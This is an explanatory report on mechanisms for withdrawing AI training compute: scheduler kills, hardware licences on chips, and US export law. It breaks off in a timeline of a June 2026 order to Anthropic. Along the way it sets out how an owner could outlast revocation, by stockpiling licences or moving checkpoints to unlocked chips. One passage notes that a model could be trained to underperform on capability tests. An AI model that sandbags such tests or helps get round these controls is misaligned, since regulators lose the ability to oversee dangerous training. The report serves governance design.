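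Elastic training lets a job continue after losing some of its machines. In PyTorch, the most common software for training large models, a developer can set a minimum and maximum number of machines for a job. If a machine disappears, the launcher stops the remaining processes, regroups them and restarts, normally from the latest checkpoint. Suppose a job running on 1,250 servers, with a minimum of 1,000, saved its latest checkpoint at 11:30 and loses one server at noon. It would lose half an hour of work and then continue on 1,249 servers. To keep it from restarting, the operator would have to take away 251 servers and prevent replacements from joining.

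A system that monitors the job from outside may also restart it. With the 11-minute gap typical of Lablup's cluster, a job killed at 12:11 could be running again at 12:22. Operators normally want these automatic restarts during a training run, but recovery software cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a fault unless someone flags it, so the operator must disable recovery before killing any jobs.

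*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at LinkedIn that write model code, submit training runs and use the results to plan further experiments. When LinkedIn's production systems need the GPUs, the company takes them away from these runs but leaves the agent running. The agent's workspace lasts for seven days, and its files and experiment history are still there when GPUs become available again. Cancelling the GPU jobs of such a system would therefore only pause its research. The operator also needs to stop the agent, or at least block the service through which it requests GPUs.

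### Taking a GPU from a running program

Schedulers routinely move GPUs from less important jobs to more important ones, which is called preemption. This shows that a running program can release its GPU quickly, but most forms of preemption are designed to preserve the work so that it can continue later.

The fastest example is a system for running trained models, not for training them. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant Group lends idle GPUs between models. When nobody is using a model, the system frees its GPU memory but keeps its weights, the numbers that training produced, in the server's ordinary memory. For one large model spread over eight GPUs, freeing the memory took about one second and restoring the model took about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes to start it from scratch.

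Halting a model in one second would be fast enough for a revocation, but it achieves little if the model can wake in four seconds. Software could put a training job to sleep in the same way, since the noon job's training state, at 11.2 gigabytes per server, would easily fit in ordinary memory. An operator that preempts a job to revoke access therefore has to end the process as well as recover the GPU.

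ModelLess also has strict rules about the order of events. It closes a model to new requests before releasing any memory, and it saves an interrupted request in a durable queue before aborting it. If a pause fails, the model stays closed until it is repaired. An operator carrying out a revocation could copy the first and last of these rules. Saving interrupted work makes sense when a more important customer needs the GPU, but in a revocation it would preserve the work the operator is trying to stop. Preserving work is still a sensible default for schedulers. In a four-hour comparison on one server, Shi and colleagues found that pausing requests produced 22% more output per unit of time that the preempted model held GPUs than aborting and repeating them.

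Preemption can also come without warning. *ReclaimNet* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 GPU machines on a university campus, whose owners lent them out and could take them back at any time. Over two months, 42% of withdrawals came without notice. Its system has a switch in the network software that cuts off the borrower's traffic in less than a millisecond, compared with about 100 milliseconds for ordinary firewall rules. Either is effectively immediate for a training job with 20-second steps, and finding the right jobs and preventing restarts takes far longer.

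### Grace periods and lost work

A job halted without a final checkpoint loses the work done since its last one, as it would in a failure. On average, that is half a checkpoint interval. A job that saves hourly on 10,000 accelerators would therefore lose an average of half an hour, or 5,000 accelerator-hours.

The amount of training lost depends on when the operator stops the job. Killing it at 12:21 without letting it save would lose 51 minutes of training, or 8,500 accelerator-hours. Stopping it just before 12:30 would lose almost an hour, while stopping it just after the 12:30 checkpoint is complete would lose a few minutes. An operator with no safety concerns might reasonably wait for the scheduled save.

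Otherwise the job needs a grace period long enough for a new checkpoint. Jia and colleagues give a test for moving a job to another machine: the time to transfer the checkpoint plus the time to restart must fit within the notice period. A job that is stopping does not need time to restart, but it may have to finish its current step. The condition becomes

p + C/B ≤ g

where p is the time left in the current step, C the size of the checkpoint, B the speed at which the cluster can write it and g the grace period. At 93 gigabytes per second, 14 terabytes take two and a half minutes to save. With up to 20 seconds for the current step, the job needs 170 seconds. Neither the 30 seconds that Slurm and Kubernetes allow by default nor SageMaker's 120 would be enough. To save within 30 seconds in the worst case, the storage system would have to accept 1.4 terabytes per second.

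The job could meet a 30-second deadline by first saving its checkpoint to the servers' own drives, which would take about six seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. The operator would then have to copy the pieces of the checkpoint elsewhere before wiping the machines. A grace period slightly too short for the job to finish saving is the worst choice, because the job runs until the deadline and leaves a checkpoint that nobody can use. A 30-second grace period would waste 83 accelerator-hours this way.

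An abrupt stop loses little work compared with the whole run. A month of training on 10,000 accelerators uses 7.2 million accelerator-hours, so a loss of 5,000 accelerator-hours is 0.07% of the total. Developers may still object to the loss, but it is a weak argument for giving the job more time when there is a serious safety reason for the revocation.

### Electrical limits

An abrupt stop also cuts the data centre's electricity demand. If each accelerator uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the noon job draws 14 megawatts, most of which would disappear within seconds of the halt.

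Changes in power demand of this size cause trouble. Meta reported in 2024, after training its Llama 3 model, that tens of thousands of GPUs can raise or lower their power use at the same moment, for example when they all wait for a checkpoint or when a job shuts down. The data centre's demand can then change suddenly by tens of megawatts, which Meta said stretches the limits of the power grid.

But as Meta's examples show, these jumps are part of normal training. Hardware faults alone could idle all 10,000 accelerators every three hours or so, without warning, so a data centre must be able to cope with sudden halts to run the job at all. At the scale of the noon example, the operator has no electrical reason to delay stopping the job.

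The largest sites are a harder case because a data centre with the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips could, by the same estimate, draw about a gigawatt. An even larger load dropped off the grid in July 2024, when repeated faults on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres there to switch to their backup supplies. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation reported that the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and that operators had to intervene to bring the voltage down. There was no blackout, but the organisation treated the event as a warning about larger losses in future. A site that generates its own power would have less room for error than one connected to a large grid.

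An operator could reduce the risk by stopping the servers in groups. Stopping ten groups at ten-second intervals would spread the drop in electrical load over a minute and a half, far less time than it takes to save a large checkpoint. Training can stop immediately even if the load has to come down slowly. In a conventional job, stopping the first group already stalls the others, and some recent Nvidia systems can keep drawing power after a workload ends and then reduce it gradually.

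## Licences checked by the chip

Cancelling a job, cutting off storage or turning off servers requires control of the machines. If the developer owns the data centre, or a smuggler has taken the chips to an unknown building, nobody else has that control. Offline licensing moves enforcement to the chip, which works only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a small file signed by a regulator or another licensor, and the chip can check the signature without a live connection. To revoke permission, the licensor stops issuing licences.

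This kind of licence is separate from an export licence, which is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad.

### Licence, meter and throttling action

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes three parts of a licensing system: a licence that states how much work a chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that restricts the chip once it has used up its allowance.

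A licence controls whatever the chip's meter counts. Clock cycles and energy measure how heavily a chip has worked, whatever the task. Data sent between chips is a closer measure of large-scale training, because chips that share a model exchange results at every step. If throttling slowed only this traffic, a chip could still run a small model by itself, whereas a complete halt would also stop uses that nobody is worried about.

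Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions on its processors, under the name Intel On Demand. This is a precedent for the basic idea, but Intel's scheme protects revenue, so it can still work if some customers cheat. Stopping a dangerous training run would require a scheme that withstands people who may spend heavily to defeat it.

### Petrie's firmware design

Two groups, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp, proposed offline licensing for AI chips in January 2024. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) turned the idea into a detailed design that a manufacturer could add by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

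Each licence contains an allowance of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip and a licence number. The licensor signs it with a private key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. The chip then follows these steps:

1. When the chip starts up, or when its allowance runs out, it looks for an unused licence in its local memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the signature is valid.
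3. If no licence passes, the chip requests one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number in secure memory, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
5. The meter falls with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The identity number stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence number stops them from using it twice. The licence number works much like a fencing token, except that the chip also refuses a number equal to the last one.

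Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

of continuous work. The licence has no expiry date. A chip with a slower clock takes longer to use it up, and a licence that nobody has loaded remains valid indefinitely. It therefore limits the amount of work after a revocation, as Parakhin's credential for 50 operations did, and limits the time only if the chip keeps running.

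Suppose a chip has r cycles left on its meter and n unused licences of N cycles each. If it runs at f cycles a second, it can continue after the revocation for

D = (r + n·N) / f

In the noon example, suppose the developer loaded a new licence on each of the 10,000 accelerators just before the issuer withdrew permission. The delay then depends on how many more licences the developer has saved:

| Unused licences per accelerator | Revocation delay | Accelerator-hours after noon | Training steps after noon |
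|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 days | 1.6 million | 29,400 |
| 1 | 13.6 days | 3.3 million | 58,800 |
| 4 | 34 days | 8.2 million | 147,000 |

With four spare licences per accelerator, the developer could complete a month-long training run after losing permission. Yet Petrie recommends letting chips store several licences if possible, so that a late delivery does not interrupt legitimate work. Under the proposed safeguard against stockpiling, the licensor would issue more licences only after receiving evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones. The chip could provide this evidence in an attestation, a signed report on its own state.

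Turning off the chip also erases the meter's remaining allowance. If a hardware fault forced one of the job's servers to reboot every three hours, the developer would need about 64 extra licences a day, compared with roughly 1,470 for normal use. After a revocation, losing the allowance in a reboot could stop a job much sooner. A conventional job with no spare licences or servers would fail at the first fault that required a reboot, perhaps within hours, but an elastic job could drop the affected server and continue.

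A licensor could issue smaller licences, but the chip has to record which ones it has used. Petrie suggests using fuses, which a chip can change only once, so that nobody can restore an earlier record. A chip may have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. If it had 100, one per licence, each licence would have to last 18 days on average for the chip to work for five years. Better protection against reuse could therefore mean a longer revocation delay. Alternatively, the chip could send a new request containing random data each time, so that it needs no permanent record.

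Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the most important security features. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before starting and can refuse older versions. Petrie could not establish how much of its secure memory was free.

The main weakness is physical tampering. Someone who has the chip might interfere with the meter, the check or the halt, each of which is a single target. Petrie considers this less serious than an attack that works cheaply on thousands of chips, because tampering may require expensive equipment and careful work on each chip.

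### Thousands of checks on each chip

A later design, from Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would remove the single target by building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new accelerator. Each block independently checks for permission and controls a minor but necessary function, such as an addition or the direction data travels.

A block generates a nonce, a random number used once, and the chip's owner passes the nonce to the licensor. The licensor returns a signed licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the licence and increases its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

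Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A national government willing to attack the chips openly would be harder to resist.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, almost all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5% of the chip's area. If a million such chips renewed every block's licence twice a day for five years, the licensor would issue about 36 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance of a new nonce matching any earlier one would be about one in 10²⁵.

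Because each licence is issued for a particular nonce, an owner cannot collect licences in advance. The owner may still be able to stockpile allowance inside the chip, since each new licence adds to the block's allowance. The designers could prevent this by capping the allowance, or the licensor could limit how often it signs licences. The nonce is a random number and does not identify the chip that produced it, so an owner could also request licences for smuggled chips unless the licensor limits each owner's licences according to the number of chips it has approved.

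Short licences also require many signatures when the blocks are independent. The noon job's 10,000 accelerators would contain 100 million blocks. Renewing their licences twice a day would require about 2,300 signatures a second, and ten-minute licences would require about 167,000 a second. The ten-minute leases for the same job needed only 33 renewals a second.

The number of blocks also makes accidental halts more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a given day, the job would have a block failure about every ten days. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work but expects manufacturers to manage the risk as they do for other chip components.

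### Why the chip does not wait for an off signal

Both designs stop the chip when permission runs out, so nobody has to send it an order to stop. The owner could block such an order. A smuggler, for example, could disconnect the chip from the internet and shield the room from radio signals. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely. An owner who blocks communication cannot obtain a renewal.

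The drawback is that a network failure can stop a legitimate owner's chips too. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore the connection. If they cannot, they could use a satellite link or carry nonces and licences on storage devices.

As with any lease, the same margin delays revocation. If a three-day licence were loaded just before noon on Wednesday, the training job could continue until noon on Saturday, using 720,000 accelerator-hours and saving 72 hourly checkpoints. The developer would also know when the allowance would run out and could save a final checkpoint just before then. Someone could then move the checkpoints to chips that need no licence.

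An ordinary stop command is still useful when the owner cooperates. The scheduler could end the job in minutes, and the licence would limit how long the chips could keep running if the command failed.

### What a chip could do without a licence

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can inspect all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip and enforce a set of rules. For example, a government could require a licence only for large training runs, so a chip without one could still do other work.

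When a licence expires, the chip could fall back to a baseline set of rules, which the proposal compares to a bill of rights. These rules would always allow certain work, which might include any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or a specific task that the authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place.

Under such rules, the noon job's 10,000 accelerators could no longer train the trillion-parameter model together. They could still work in small groups, or run an approved model to answer users' questions. An outage or a mistaken refusal would do less damage, so the licensor could reasonably issue shorter licences than it would if expiry disabled the chips entirely.

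The baseline rules would have to be right from the start. Petrie and colleagues warn that making owners install a correction would be difficult, so a loophole might remain open for the life of the chip. Authorities might also approve a model irrevocably and later discover that people can misuse it. Even the limit on cluster size requires a way to confirm that a supposedly small cluster has too little outside bandwidth to join a larger one.

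The guarantee processor would need regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if the owner did not install them. At that interval, a reluctant owner could delay a new rule by up to three months, so a short operating licence is better suited to an urgent revocation.

Rules could also stop a training run without waiting for an official decision or for the licence to expire. The processor could require regular tests of the model's capabilities and halt training if a score exceeded a threshold. This would work only if the tests were reliable, and developers might train a model to do badly on them. Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem.

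Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that this design's single enclosure is easier to protect than embedded blocks spread across a chip's surface, but creates a single point of failure. No published work has measured how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. A third option is to adapt the performance counters already on chips such as the H100. Ansari expects this to be the cheapest option but also the weakest against a determined opponent, because manufacturers built those counters to find faults and firmware can access them.

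### What current chips can do

Neither of Petrie's designs nor the guarantee processor is in commercial use. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that on-chip metering was technically plausible but had no working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. This is much longer than Petrie's 2024 estimate for a firmware update, but the estimate by Aarne and colleagues covers more ambitious hardware.

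Nvidia's current data-centre chips can provide evidence about themselves but do not enforce a licence to operate. Fleet Intelligence, a service that Nvidia made generally available in May 2026, collects information on the use, condition and configuration of a customer's GPUs. It can also verify that a Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it cannot do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

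The customer installs the read-only program that collects this information. According to Nvidia, the program cannot change how a GPU operates. A missing report could prompt an inspection, but the chip would keep working in the meantime.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia was using its Fleet Intelligence service to monitor more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. The requirement makes it harder to move chips unnoticed, but it does not let Nvidia turn them off.

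### The Chip Security Act

Pending US legislation also focuses on finding chips. The first version of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to a year. Another committee draft would have accepted regular on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms, so the chip itself might not have needed a new feature.

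The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

A measure before the US Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

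Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill could lead to kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, describes the bill as forbidding them. However, the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, so a company could still add one voluntarily.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also points to a provision for studying further controls. In the versions it examined, the Commerce Department would have to assess whether chips needed them, and they could include reduced performance or a kill switch. Neither provision would establish offline licensing. But if the government later introduced licences, the licensor could use location reports to decide which ones not to renew.

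### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia opposes any built-in way to disable its chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that hackers and hostile governments could exploit such a control. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres, and users could not remove a flaw built into the hardware. The company also argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

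Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a way to read the encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and the government's access reduced people's confidence in it.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in customers trusting its chips. China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*, and Nvidia denied that they did. A visible licensing system might make foreign customers even more reluctant to depend on American chips.

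These objections are strongest against a secret control that obeys a remote command. Offline licensing has no such command for a hacker to send. A hacker could still interrupt the supply of licences, but licences that last for days would give the licensor time to restore it. Unlike the Clipper Chip, the system does not need access to users' data. Petrie's security blocks send out only random numbers, although the operators of a secure data centre with no outside connection may object even to that.

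A government could also limit licensing to the chips that matter for large-scale training. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so most of the scanners, cars and game consoles that Nvidia mentions could stay outside the system.

Nvidia's point about a single failure is harder to answer. Thousands of security blocks protect against tampering with one part of the chip, but they may all rely on the same signing key.

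### Stolen keys, lost keys and abuse of power

Anyone who stole the licensor's private key could issue unlimited licences, and revocation would no longer work. Destroying every copy of the key would eventually disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and storing keys in specialised secure hardware. Backups protect against loss, but each copy is another one that could be stolen. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from theft or loss.

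The licensor might also abuse its power. A government could refuse to renew the licences of a foreign competitor or a domestic critic, or threaten to during a trade dispute. Chip manufacturers also have conflicts of interest, since refusing licences to customers is bad publicity. Petrie therefore suggests that manufacturers distribute licences but not decide who receives them.

Requiring signatures from several independent parties would reduce all three risks. Suppose there are n signers and a licence needs k of them. A thief must then obtain k keys to forge a licence, and chips stop receiving licences if n − k + 1 signers refuse or lose their keys. For nine signers, the choices look like this:

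| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Signers who can stop licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, any country can keep its own chips running, so the other eight cannot revoke its permission. If all nine must sign, one country can disable everyone's chips. Requiring six signatures, in line with Petrie's suggestion of two-thirds, avoids both problems.

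However, no value of k makes revocation easy and abuse difficult, because both require the same number of refusals. Petrie and colleagues propose baseline rules that help by limiting what a refusal can take away. They also suggest requiring evidence of which licences the authorities have issued or withheld, which would make abuse easier to detect.

If the licensor's private key is stolen, recovery depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. In the firmware design, an update can replace the public key, but an owner who benefits from forged licences has an incentive not to install it. The guarantee processor could force the change at the next compulsory update, within three months in the example. Petrie's main security block has the public key built into its circuits, so nobody can change the key.

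### When a signature scheme fails

A hardwired public key prevents anyone from substituting another, but it also commits the chip to one method of checking signatures. A mathematical weakness in that method could let an attacker forge licences without stealing a key. Requiring six of nine signatures would then offer no protection if all the signers used the same method.

Quantum computers are the best-known threat of this kind. Petrie warns that they may be able to break commonly used public-key methods.

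Petrie's main block uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. A manufacturer would take a considerable risk by making it a chip's only protection, because the circuit, unlike a website, can't change its signature scheme through a software update. If licences can be forged, the circuit will accept them for as long as the chip works.

The firmware design is more flexible because an update can replace the method used to check licences. But the chip also relies on a signature to confirm that the update is genuine. If the signature check is built into the hardware and uses a vulnerable method, an attacker could install firmware that doesn't check licences.

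To guard against such failures, Petrie proposes putting several types of security block on each chip, including some that use quantum-resistant signatures. Because each type controls functions that the chip needs, an attacker who could forge licences for one type would still have to defeat the others. Another type avoids public-key signatures by using secret keys that the chip shares with the licensor, but an attacker with physical access to the chip could try to extract those keys.

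One type of licence uses no cryptography. The block and the licensor share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 that the block selects at random. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who had recorded every licence would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest. There would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. If the block allowed one attempt a second, trying them all would take about a year.

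To conserve the secret, these blocks would need licences that last a month. The longer licences would not delay revocation while the other blocks worked, because the chip stops as soon as any essential function stops. But if attackers could forge licences for all the other types of block, the revocation delay could increase from days to a month.

### Chips without a lock

Even a secure design does not cover chips that people already own. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms, and that each year of delay leaves more of them in use. Security blocks cannot solve this problem, because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip.

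A firmware update might be enough for some existing chips. Petrie suggests that governments make it compulsory or offer owners a reason to install it, such as easier approval for future purchases or continued warranty cover. Attestation could then confirm that the chip had the new firmware and would refuse older versions.

The share of unlocked chips could fall quickly if every new chip had a lock. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, chips sold before locks were added would provide half of the total after ten months and about 4% after four years. These older chips would keep working until they wore out or their owners retired them, so a group that had collected 10,000 could still use them for the noon job. A smuggler has no warranty or future approval to lose, so has little reason to install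 the update.

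## Laws and orders that withdraw access to compute

A legal order can stop chips of any age, including those with no built-in lock, because it tells a person to switch them off. The authorities can usually find that person, since a data centre with 10,000 accelerators has an owner, staff and a large electricity bill. However, the order stops the chips only once the person who receives it acts.

### Refusing, revoking and stopping

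A government can refuse a new licence, revoke a licence in force, or order work in progress to stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of advanced chips, has some version of all three powers.

Refusing a licence application can take months. *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on licence applications, gives the bureau 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. Some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions, may not count towards the 90 days. If the bureau intends to refuse, it has five days to tell the applicant, who then has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless the bureau changes its mind, and the applicant has another 45 days to appeal. The applicant can't ship the chips while waiting, so the slow pace doesn't weaken the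 control.

An export licence generally lasts four years, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can revoke it at any time without notice, even if nobody has broken a rule. The bureau (2011) made clear in an amendment to the regulation that it can also revoke a licence to prevent a permitted export that later raises a foreign policy concern.

An export licence mainly permits a shipment, so revoking it does not bring back chips that have already arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation or suspension of licenses* requires the licence holder only to keep its records afterwards. It doesn't mention switching off chips that the holder has already delivered.

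The bureau can also stop a shipment at any stage and order a ship to unload the goods at any port of call. According to the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, the bureau can temporarily deny a company's export privileges to prevent an imminent violation. The company would then have trouble getting more chips, but it is less clear whether the order would also apply to computation on chips it already has.

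Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a US federal court to issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. The order binds the party it names, the party's staff, and anyone who has received notice and is actively working with those people, which might include a cloud provider. But the court needs a legal ground for the order, and training a model that turns out to be good at hacking is not in itself illegal.

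| Legal act | Who must act | By when | Effect on a running job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new licence | The applicant, who has to wait | Decision within 90 days, final 45 days after notice | None, unless the job's provider needs the licence to continue |
| Revoke a licence | The bureau, then the licence holder | Immediately, without notice | None stated for chips already delivered |
| Order work to stop | Whoever the order names, usually the provider | The time set in the order | Halts once the provider ends the job |

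### Who needs a licence to rent out chips

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has also controlled some rented compute. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give certain companies a significant amount of computing power. These are companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies with a parent based in one of those places.

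The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up over all the chips the company can use. TPP is the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If the noon job's 10,000 accelerators were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 13 times the threshold.

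The rule also applies after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 10,000 accelerators for local customers and later rents them to a developer based in Shanghai. The bureau treats this change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original export. An export licence used to be mainly a check at the border. For the data centre's operator, it is now closer to a condition on continued use, though nobody checks compliance automatically.

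The operator also has to look beyond its direct customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that is training a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre does not give a chip supplier enough information about how it checks its customers, the supplier has to assume the chips are for a restricted use unless it can resolve the doubt.

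Some lawyers question whether the bureau has this authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A provider told to drop a large customer might therefore challenge the rule in court, and a judge could suspend the rule during the case.

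### Ninety days for existing customers

A data centre that was already providing significant compute to a restricted company before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the data centre must have obtained the licence by then, and that an application is not enough.

The bureau's timetable makes it hard to get a decision before the deadline. The bureau normally has 90 days to decide an application, which is as long as the whole transition period. If it registered an application on 1 December, it could take until 1 March, 12 days after the deadline, without being late. A provider that has done everything correctly may therefore have to stop serving the customer because the permission expires before the bureau answers.

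The penalty for continuing without a licence is less direct than a halt order. The rule requires existing providers to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". This threatens a provider's supply of new chips but leaves its existing ones running. The threat is serious because most large data centres need regular deliveries from Nvidia. But a provider that has all the chips it needs, or expects to be cut off anyway, has less reason to comply.

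The deadline applies to the provider's whole service, not to individual jobs. The provider has to decide when to stop accepting new jobs, whether to let running jobs save a checkpoint, and when to end them through its scheduler. If new jobs for an existing customer count as part of the same service, the Shanghai developer could start and finish a month-long training run within the 90 days.

It is also unclear which providers can rely on the transition period. WilmerHale note that the rule does not define "significant" here or identify the prohibition that the new licence would lift. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds that the rule is also inconsistent about recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. One part exempts them from the licence requirement, but the introduction implies that their providers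 need a licence after 90 days.

The biggest uncertainty concerns data centres with one dominant customer. An older rule restricts the export of chips "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau thinks this rule has always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power. The bureau suggests that companies that broke the rule report themselves. If the noon job used most of a data centre's computing power, the operator might have been in violation before November, and the 90 days might not protect it.

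Katten advise data centres to include in their contracts the right to suspend or terminate service. A provider without that right might have to choose between breaking its contract and breaking export law, and would probably spend some of the 90 days negotiating.

### Goods in transit and jobs in progress

Under a savings clause in the November rule, a shipment that was en route on 19 November and did not need a licence under the old rules can continue if it arrives within 30 days. The clause protects people who acted lawfully when they sent the goods and cannot easily call them back. Under its general power to revoke, by contrast, the bureau could order the same ship to unload at its next port.

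A law that withdraws access to compute could include a savings clause for jobs, but it would have to define which jobs are "en route". The noon job clearly is. The developer's second job is like goods that have complete papers but are still in a warehouse, so it would not qualify under the test for shipments.

Restarts are harder to classify. If each restart counted as a new job, the savings clause would protect the noon job only until its first fault, perhaps three hours later. If it counted as the same job, the developer could change the code between attempts and train something else under the old permission. ByteDance's engineers changed code between runs for ordinary reasons, so an inspector could not treat every change as evasion.

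A training run also differs from a shipment of chips because the model may become more capable with each extra day of training. The table shows how much the noon job could do under different wind-down periods.

| Job may continue | Accelerator-hours | Training steps | Hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the next checkpoint, at 12:30 | 5,000 | 90 | 1 |
| 30 days, as for goods in transit | 7.2 million | 129,600 | 720 |
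| 90 days, as for existing customers | 21.6 million | 388,800 | 2,160 |

Many training jobs have less than thirty days left, so the clause would let them finish. That may be fair if the government has changed its trade policy and has no particular concern about the model. If it fears what the model could do, the order to unload at the next port is a better precedent. The equivalent for a training job would be an order to stop at the next checkpoint, though the government may want it stopped even sooner.

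### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, a US government order withdrew access within hours to two finished AI models made by Anthropic, the American company behind Claude. The order did not restrict the chips Anthropic uses to train models.

Demir (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm on Friday 12 June and demanded that it withdraw the newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply or face licensing restrictions. Axios's source said that officials cited a threat to national security without giving details, and that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. An official, however, told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back.

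The rest of the timetable comes mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials contact Anthropic and give it 90 minutes |
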